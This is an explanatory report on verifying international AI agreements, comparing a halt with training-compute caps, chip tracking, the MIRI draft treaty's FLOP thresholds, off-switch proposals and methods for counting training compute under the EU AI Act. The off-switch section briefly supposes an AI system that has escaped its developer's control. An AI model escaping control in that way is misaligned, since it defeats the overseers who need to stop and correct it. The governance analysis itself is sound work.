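# Verifying a halt to AI development compared with verifying a limit on training

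## What an AI agreement would restrict and how compliance is checked

Several research and campaign groups have proposed international agreements to restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Some want a halt, which would bar anyone from training a system more capable than those that already exist. Others would accept a training cap, which would let development continue and forbid or license only training runs that use more than a stated amount of computation. A limit can also be a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to train it.

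A government that signs any of these agreements gives up something its rivals may secretly keep. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) argues that states may therefore be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check. What they would have to check depends on how developers build AI systems.

### Compute, algorithms and data

AI development has three main inputs. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips multiplied by the time they run. Algorithms are the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it, and the way engineers divide the work among thousands of chips. Data is the text, images and other material the network learns from. Training produces a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* compares them to knobs that set how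 a model processes information. More data generally calls for more parameters, and training more parameters on more data takes more compute.

A better algorithm can bring a model to the same level of ability with fewer chips, so developers could still advance AI under a rule that froze only compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for restricting research as well as hardware in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Their draft treaty aims to halt AI development and would enforce the halt largely through a low limit on training compute.

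The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most compute. In this stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training is any training that follows, including fine-tuning on narrower material and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the attempts that score well. Scher and colleagues also class as post-training any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect, because developers have openly released the weights of many such models and no treaty can recall those copies. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, which doesn't change its parameters.

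Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification. So if an agreement bans large training runs and a state says its data centres do only inference, the other parties need a way to check that claim.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

Most proposals try to control AI through chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons for this approach. Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of chips in one large building that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so an owner or a government can deny people access to them. Officials can quantify computing power. A few firms dominate the key steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict, because a person can copy a file without removing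 the original.

A few companies dominate the AI chip trade. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022. Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and very few buyers could pay for that many without leaving financial records.

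Control is looser in practice than this suggests. Huawei's chips come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and made up about 6% of the 2025 total. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. But the Chinese government has no duty to help enforce export controls that other states impose on it. If China joined an agreement, its own customs officers would be obliged to look for the same shipments. They might not look hard, which is one reason the other parties would want their own evidence.

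*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors monitor both chips and data centres, but rely more on the chips. Only a handful of factories make the chips, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to find. Advances in distributed training also let a violator spread training across many sites instead of building one conspicuous data centre.

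### From chips and days to FLOP

An agreement can limit the total computation used to train a model or the speed of the chips. Both are measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. Total computation is the number of operations in the training run, written FLOP, and chip speed is the number of operations per second, written FLOP/s.

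Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as a capacity of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a format that gives each number sixteen binary digits. To get from chips to the size of a training run, multiply four things:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the third term is always below one; a half is a realistic if optimistic value. At half its 16-bit speed, one H100 performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 86,400, or about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, in a day. Sixteen of them would need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft requires developers to report a run and get approval. With 8-bit numbers, the chips work twice as fast and would need 7.3 days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24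 FLOP, which 2,000 H100s could perform in five weeks at the 16-bit rate.

Sources define an H100-equivalent using different levels of precision, which causes some confusion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100. An H100 is one H100-equivalent under either definition, but another chip may count as somewhat more or less depending on the precision used. On the 8-bit measure, the world's stock has passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

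### Verification, breaches and significant violations

Verification means the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping the agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart note that these methods mostly work by detecting violations. The idea comes from arms control, where it covers much more than inspection. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, lists five components: the treaty's language, monitoring by satellites and inspectors to collect data, analysis of that data, evaluation of whether the other side has complied, and a way to resolve the matter if it has not. Woolf calls evaluation essentially political, because the data nearly always leave some doubt and leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters.

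Woolf writes that the United States has in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. That standard allows for small breaches going undetected. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also says that total certainty is unobtainable, so governments have to ask what scale of evasion would be militarily significant.

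A breach is any departure from the text of an agreement, and a significant violation is a breach large enough to defeat the agreement's purpose. The MIRI draft requires owners to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A university department with 20 undeclared H100s would be in breach, but it would have to run them continuously for between about a year and a half and a little over three years to reach the forbidden level, depending on the numerical precision used. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach it in less than three days. In three months it could perform nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

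The draft gives this difference little legal significance, because it presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would still have to consider the difference, if only because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) per country each year, and they could not use many of those on basements.

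A few missiles above a treaty limit seldom change the balance between two large arsenals, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could kill everyone. On their view, one missed project is enough to defeat the whole agreement, so the arms-control standard fits AI awkwardly in this respect. They also admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they put the limit below the level at which they expect danger and accept that it forbids some harmless work. This margin allows inspectors to miss a violation at first and still act in time, but no one can say with much confidence how large it is.

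Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even robust proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations does not establish whether the model is safe. Inspection cannot make up for a badly chosen rule, because every party could comply fully and what the rule was meant to prevent could still happen.

### Three tasks for chips and one for research

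If chips are the point of control, checking an agreement means knowing where they are and what they are used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under some form of control. (A GPU is the type of processor from which most AI chips descend.) Building on the MIRI draft, the paper divides the work into three tasks and gives each a test of success.

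One task is to ensure that no monitored facility uses its chips in violation of the agreement. On-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic all help, as does rerunning a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. If these don't give enough assurance, inspectors can have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider this task solvable even in the worst case, though switching off the chips would not be a minor step for a state that had built its economy around them.

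Every new chip covered by the agreement would have to end up in a monitored facility. Inspectors would follow chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and would stop production at any factory where they could not do this. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so if the same few per cent of it escaped monitoring each year, the amount escaping would keep growing.

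A search for undeclared chips succeeds if no hidden site, or set of sites, is large enough to violate the agreement. Of the 20.2 million chips in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to small known firms and unknown ones. An inspector who knows a chip's owner still knows only whom to ask about it, and smaller sites are harder to recognize from the outside.

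Keeping track of new chips reduces the work of finding hidden ones. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, the search for hidden chips is a single large effort at the start of the agreement, and the number left to find can only shrink as old chips wear out. If some new chips escape monitoring, the search has to continue indefinitely.

Other writers use similar categories. Wasil and colleagues look for two violations, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Baker and colleagues separate hidden sites from known ones. At known sites, they ask whether the declared work is what the owner claims and whether the declarations account for all of the machines' time. The second check is easy to overlook, but without it a company could describe its daytime training runs accurately and leave out what the same chips do at night.

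None of these tasks covers research. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only hardware and leave research bans to future work, although they list monitoring where researchers are employed as one way to find hidden chips. But better algorithms reduce the hardware a violator needs, so inspectors would have to control more of it. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, along with training methods that would work outside monitored sites and the design of more efficient AI chips. Checking these restrictions is a fourth task, and it relies mainly on evidence from people. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, keeping records of where they work, placing auditors inside high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret programme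 with many researchers and chips, but a few people working out a new approach on ordinary computers could escape detection.

Both a halt and a training cap may require all four tasks: supervising declared chips, tracking new ones, searching for hidden ones and checking research. The amount of each task differs, since one agreement may leave much frontier training to supervise and the other may push a violator towards small hidden sites or better algorithms. The hardest task may therefore differ too.

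## The proposed agreements, from a full halt to a high training cap

The published proposals range from switching off AI chips to licensing only the largest training runs. They differ in how much compute a run may use, whether people may keep running and modifying existing models, and whether research may continue. Two agreements both called a halt can therefore require quite different work from inspectors.

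### What each kind of agreement forbids

The strictest option is a shutdown, in which owners switch off their AI chips and inspectors check that the chips stay off. Nobody can use that hardware, even to run old models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes a possible shutdown in a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, in which world leaders act only after AI has become very capable and done substantial harm. Whether the chips could come back on would depend on how well inspectors could by then tell safe work from dangerous work. A shutdown makes most sense if an existing model is dangerous merely to run, because a ban on training would come too late to deal with it.

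A halt can leave existing systems in use while barring more capable ones, though not all researchers use the word this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a halt as a global moratorium on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI, which is closer to a shutdown. But the draft treaty that Barnett and Scher published with two MIRI colleagues six months later lets people keep using today's models.

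A low training cap is set below the largest runs developers have already carried out, so developers can advance only by using compute more efficiently. A high cap is set above those runs, so developers can continue to scale up until they reach it. Proposals of this kind usually add a lower threshold at which developers must report a run or get a licence.

A capability threshold might require a halt to development or tighter security once a model can copy itself and operate without human help. None of the detailed proposals relies on capability alone, though some add capability rules to a compute limit. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to ban superintelligence for two decades, also prohibits dangerous capabilities such as AI self-improvement, according to Barnett and colleagues.

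### How the MIRI draft turns a halt into numbers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for a halt. Its first article commits each party not to develop superintelligence and not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Inspectors cannot measure such advances, so a later article uses three amounts of training compute instead.

Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run before it starts and give the treaty's technical body an estimate of the compute and access to the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present at the site, and either can refuse permission. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying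 abilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training.

The third number, 10^23 FLOP, limits further training of models that existed before the agreement. A company could keep offering a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but it could not use more than a thousandth of that amount on a new round of training.

The technical body may approve exceptions to these limits for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other work it considers safe, and some of the exempted training runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP. Its director-general can also change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it.

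The best-specified proposal for a halt combines a low training cap with restrictions on research. A low cap alone would only slow development for a time, so stopping it would require both. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years. If research continued freely, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would by then permit models about as capable as a cap of 10^27 permits today.

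MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* distinguishes two aims for a limit on training. Someone worried about job losses might want a limit so low that no new model ever surpasses the old ones, because even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, so it does not insist that AI stop improving entirely. It hopes that the danger lies some way above existing models, but keeps the limit below the 2025 frontier as a precaution. If researchers could show where the danger began, the same reasoning would allow a higher limit, which would turn the halt into a cap.

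### Why the limits are where they are

MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before the run begins, so they are less likely to cross a compute limit by accident, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. Compute also roughly tracks capability, and would track it more closely if an agreement stopped algorithms from improving.

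There is no accepted way to calculate the right limit on training compute. AI companies forecast the performance of large models with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to smaller experiments. The curves relate training compute to a model's error when it predicts text it has not seen. Nobody can tell from that error whether the model could design a weapon or automate AI research. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement, but negotiators would have to choose the first limits without them.

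MIRI therefore describes its limits as gambles. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. It is also betting that runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor, are too small to produce one even if a developer has secretly improved the algorithms.

The ban at 10^24 FLOP is set slightly below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would have cost around a million dollars. MIRI expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect. If efficiency tripled each year until then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 in 2025. That range includes both models, so a run within the limit could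 match them by the time the treaty took effect. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest efficiency is improving even faster.

The lower limit on modifying old models is meant to stop people from making large improvements to copies they have downloaded. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with weights that anyone could download. The lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. By monitoring runs just above it, the technical body would also see whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban.

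MIRI decided not to give ease of verification much priority in these choices. It acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. A stricter limit is therefore harder to check in this respect, which is a reason for a higher one. MIRI also doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, the size at which the draft's duty to declare chips begins.

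MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The comparison supports a low limit, but it does not show why the limit should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI accepts this and says it is not committed to the specific figures.

### Higher caps and what they count

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a ban that begins a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. He expects this cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but not artificial general intelligence that could seriously disrupt society. For that he relies on national laws, which would make developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability liable for the harm those systems did, even without proof of negligence,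 unless the developers could make an affirmative case that a system was safe.

Aguirre's cap applies to all the computation that contributed to a model, including fine-tuning and data preparation. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), the large model's training counts toward the small model's total. The owner of a model that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train could add no more than 10^26 FLOP of fine-tuning over the model's lifetime. The MIRI draft limits each run separately and, for a model that predates the agreement, does not count the original training. An inspector would therefore need a model's whole history to apply Aguirre's rule, but only information about the present run to apply the draft's.

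*A Narrow Path* would also ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals. It would require a further licence to make an existing model more capable, however much compute that took. Aguirre calls the plan more centralised than his own because it would channel all frontier development through a single international body. He endorses it but thinks it would take more political will.

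*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would prevent training above a critical amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list the proposal as a ban above 10^25 FLOP. But in its discussion of thresholds, the earlier paper mentions 10^25 only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite and as a level that triggers closer scrutiny, so it is safer to treat the number as an illustration.

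The table sets out the main limits. The last column assumes H100 chips running at half their 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight from | Further training of existing models | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP: report, approval, monitoring | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | 2.3 days |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10^25 FLOP, as an illustration | No separate level | No separate limit | 23 days |
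| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Licence if capability increases | 6.4 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: report, registration | Counts toward the model's total | 6.4 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe Aguirre's lower level as a licensing requirement, but under his main provisions developers would report their compute, starting at 10^25 FLOP. In his example of how the United States might begin, they would register such runs in a government database.

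The last column shows how much a hidden site matters under each rule. Exceeding either 10^27 cap with 10,000 undeclared H100s would take more than six years. By then the hardware would be obsolete, and someone might well have revealed the site.

Both of the higher caps come with a limit on computing speed. Aguirre's is 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and it applies to systems as they produce output. He includes it because a model within the training cap could still become dangerous if it ran on an enormous number of chips. *A Narrow Path* sets its speed limit at 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would stop many projects long before the cap on total compute did. The MIRI draft has no speed limit, but it requires monitoring of all but the smallest clusters.

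Any fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and the proposals handle this differently. MIRI tries to stop the improvement. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the cap, guided by a broad set of capability tests. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP matched a score that had previously taken 10^25, regulators would have grounds to halve the cap. This avoids policing researchers, but each reduction means that smaller clusters could break the cap, so the search for hidden chips gets harder each year.

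Proponents also disagree about how intrusive checking would have to be. Aguirre argues that a few companies control the supply of AI chips and that their cooperation would be enough to verify a cap. The chips would send back measurements of their own use, and nobody would need access to a developer's data or models. Scher and colleagues object to this kind of plan because remote checks are at an early stage and an owner could decline to update a chip's software. They want inspectors to know where the chips are and have physical access to them. Their objection is strong when the owner is a state determined to cheat, and it applies to a high cap as much as to a halt. However, a high cap leaves more room for error, because a few thousand chips outside the system could not do much.

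### The off switch

Many governments are unwilling to halt AI development now, but might want to be able to halt it later. Barnett and Scher call this ability an off switch. It consists of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI work around the world and keep it stopped, for decades if necessary. Because building an off switch would not commit anyone to using it, Barnett and Scher hope it will attract governments that doubt the case for a halt but worry about terrorism or an unstable arms race.

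Authorities might use an off switch to stop one kind of activity and leave others running, or to impose a pause of a few months. Barnett and Scher divide a full halt into three stages. Authorities would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow, during which negotiators would prepare a moratorium that could last much longer. The United States might pause alone at the start if its companies were far enough ahead, but the later stages would have to include China and eventually everyone else.

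Very little of this has been worked out in detail. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions across several possible futures, and some of those about the off switch are elementary. They ask whether an American president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do so, which agency would give the order, and how to keep an illegitimate authority from seizing the controls. They also ask how far capable models could spread before an off switch was no longer feasible.

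Barnett and Scher consider it especially important to work out what compute governments would need to monitor after a halt. The answer depends on the halt's purpose and on which activities are dangerous. A halt meant to prevent human extinction might allow activities that one meant to prevent a million deaths could not. If a modest amount of fine-tuning could turn an existing model into a serious threat, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller clusters than if only large new training runs were dangerous. If merely running a model were dangerous, they would have to monitor inference too. Barnett and Scher want to monitor as little as safety allows. MIRI's later draft gives provisional answers. It restricts training, leaves the use of existing models alone, and exempts only very small clusters from monitoring.

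Hardware could provide part of the switch. Under the offline licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, each chip receives a fixed budget of computation and stops or slows sharply when the budget runs out. The owner then needs a new licence from an outside authority, which would refuse to issue one during a pause. Licences can be delivered on a physical device, so the method works even on chips with no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version based on firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but warn that a well-resourced owner might tamper with it or forge licences. Making the chips themselves resistant to tampering would take several years of research.

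Barnett and Scher call broad support from key decision makers, rather than engineering, "the most difficult hurdle" to building an off switch. Their agenda therefore includes demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and research into the objections officials are likely to raise, alongside work on chips and inspections.

### Which techniques are ready

Barnett and colleagues grade 35 techniques that could help to halt or restrict AI. A high grade means that the technique faces no technological hurdle, and a medium grade means that using it in the real world would take significant effort. A low grade means that the technique lacks even a working prototype, or that important parts of it remain undefined. The table gives their grades as of July 2025.

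| Area | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; periodic inspections; continuous monitoring of data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new factories; verified factory shutdowns | Controls on equipment and materials; factory inspections | Checking that new chips contain the agreed control mechanisms |
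| Monitoring compute | Setting compute thresholds; controls at the data centre | Setting capability thresholds; deciding which data centres to monitor; inference-only chips | Controls built into chips; software monitoring; monitoring consumer computers |
| Monitoring developers | Reporting of capabilities; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
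| Limiting the spread of models | Restricted access; limits on open release | Security for weights and for algorithmic secrets | Models tied to particular hardware; models that resist fine-tuning |
| Research | Tracking key personnel; instructing AI models not to help with banned research | Defining and banning dangerous research; surveillance of research | None |

The techniques with high grades mostly rely on people on site or on paperwork. Those with low grades include the chip-level controls that would let lawful work continue with fewer inspectors. An agreement that took effect soon would therefore have to rely on intrusive visits, or on keeping chips switched off where visits were not enough. Barnett and colleagues urge governments to develop the missing hardware before they need it.

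The grades measure only technological readiness. Tracking researchers scores high because it requires no new technology, but a government might find it politically impossible. Espionage also scores high, although no treaty could guarantee its success.

Barnett and colleagues also match the techniques to five plans: Last-minute Wake-up, a moratorium on making new AI chips, *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. All five require substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, data-centre monitoring or restrictions on manufacturing. Most also require securing model weights and restricting open release, because a dangerous model may be impossible to control once it has spread.

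The plans differ beyond this common base. Last-minute Wake-up starts after capable models exist, so it might have to restrict inference and post-training as well as new training. It also bans research into better algorithms. The chip moratorium depends mainly on monitoring factories, and its designers think it might delay dangerous AI for decades if it begins early enough, even without control of existing chips. Aguirre's plan depends heavily on controls built into chips, which are among the least developed techniques in the inventory. A high cap requires less policing of small sites and researchers than a halt, but Aguirre's version depends on equipment that nobody has built yet. Barnett and colleagues call their assessments preliminary, and those who proposed the three earlier plans have not endorsed them.

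### Research that leaves the rule open

Other researchers work on verification without choosing a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four give no threshold, including the work by Baker and colleagues and a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. These groups ask how a state could prove facts about its declared computing to a rival that does not trust it. They consider measurements taken on and around the chips, and cryptographic proofs of training, which would let an outsider confirm which code, data and amount of compute produced a model while protecting the developer's secrets.

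The answers would be useful under almost any agreement. A method that can prove a run used less than 10^24 FLOP can probably prove the same for 10^27, and a state under a halt could use related methods to show that its chips were only running old models. MIRI cites Baker and colleagues for the claim that outsiders can verify a model's total training compute, so its draft depends on this work succeeding.

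However, the open-ended agendas' proofs about declared computing provide no information about chips that a state has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that existing proposals concentrate on monitored facilities and pay less attention to hidden ones, and they consider hidden capacity the problem that decides whether verification succeeds. They do not recommend that researchers work only on this problem, since progress may be harder there. Work on declared sites also faces a basic problem, because most of these proposals write their rules in FLOP, and MIRI concedes that experts have not yet fully agreed on how to count them.

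## Measuring training compute close to a legal limit

Under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a run of 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP is lawful and one of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP is a violation. An inspector cannot measure a run that precisely without examining the developer's code. Even people with all the records can arrive at different totals, because they disagree about which computations to include.

Much of the detailed work on measuring training compute comes from the European Union. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and do not speak for the Commission. They describe two ways to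 estimate training compute, and the European Commission (2025) accepts both in its guidelines for developers.

### Counting from the model and from the hardware

One method starts from the model. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense transformer uses all its parameters on every token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

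training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

An inspector who uses the simple formula needs to know the size of the model and of its training data, which many developers keep secret. The formula also leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in a passage, and this computation grows with the passage's length. The error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation, a difference of about 6%. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

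The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved), as in the earlier H100 calculations. Developers regard most of these figures as less sensitive than a model's design. Utilisation is the hardest to determine, and is typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training. The method counts everything the chips did, including failed experiments and unrelated jobs, but misses any computing the developer bought elsewhere.

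Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research that they cite, using some guessed inputs, found differences of up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model.

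### One run counted both ways

Suppose a developer trains a dense model of 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Estimating compute from the parameter and token counts gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 1.008 × 10^24 FLOP. The run exceeds a limit of 10^24 FLOP by less than 1%, and training on 20 billion fewer tokens would have kept it within the limit.

Suppose the developer used 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Together, the chips perform about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day at 16-bit precision. They need about 29.5 days to finish, and the two methods agree.

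They agree only because the example fixes utilisation at exactly 40%. If inspectors know the number of chips and the dates, but know only that utilisation was between 35% and 45%, their estimate ranges from 0.88 to 1.13 × 10^24 FLOP. If they know only the typical utilisation range of 20% to 60%, it ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In both cases the legal limit falls inside the range, so they cannot tell whether the developer exceeded it.

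A more exact utilisation figure from the developer would add little independent evidence. Developers usually calculate utilisation by comparing the number of tokens processed per second with the most the chips could process, a calculation that depends on the model's size. A developer hiding a tenth of the training tokens could understate utilisation by a tenth, and the two estimates would still match.

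### What to include in the total

Sparse models use only some of their parameters on each token. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters in use. For a model that uses 70 billion of its 700 billion parameters at a time, counting all of them would make the compute estimate ten times too high. Their method is a sound measure of computation, but it requires an inspector to know how the model routes its tokens as well as how large it is.

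The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. If the 1,000 H100s in the example had used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, they would have performed 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 29.5 days. An inspector who wrongly assumed 16-bit numbers would count only half of these operations. When jobs at different precisions share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format, which may overstate the total.

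They are less consistent about models trained with one-bit parameters, which replace most multiplications with additions. For these, they suggest the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which would cut the example run to 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy saved, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. If negotiators accepted the figure, a developer could do about 37 times as much training under the same limit.

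Chips also often repeat work to save memory, discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight, and would take the example run from 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated work. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would include it, because they think every exclusion gives developers a way to make a project look smaller.

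The same disagreement extends to failed runs. Erben and colleagues leave out abandoned experiments because they add to general knowledge but do not change the final model's parameters. The Commission also excludes experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, except compute used purely to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against a safety exemption because training meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable.

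Synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, can change the total much more. The Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including samples the developer threw away, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote all 2.4 trillion tokens for the example run, and the developer kept one sample in ten, the model would have generated 24 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, that would take about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the computation used for the training itself. The Commission's total would be 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.0 × 10^24 if the developer published the data.

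Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate data that another developer could reuse, but count the computation used to generate data for one model at one stage of its training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP, so a count that left out the games would have missed nearly all the computation.

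When a developer distils a model from a stronger "teacher", the parties must decide whether to count the compute used to train the teacher. Aguirre would count it, and so would Casper and colleagues, who give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its widely quoted training budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which it was partly distilled. Casper and colleagues credited a draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting the teacher's training, but the final version excludes it.

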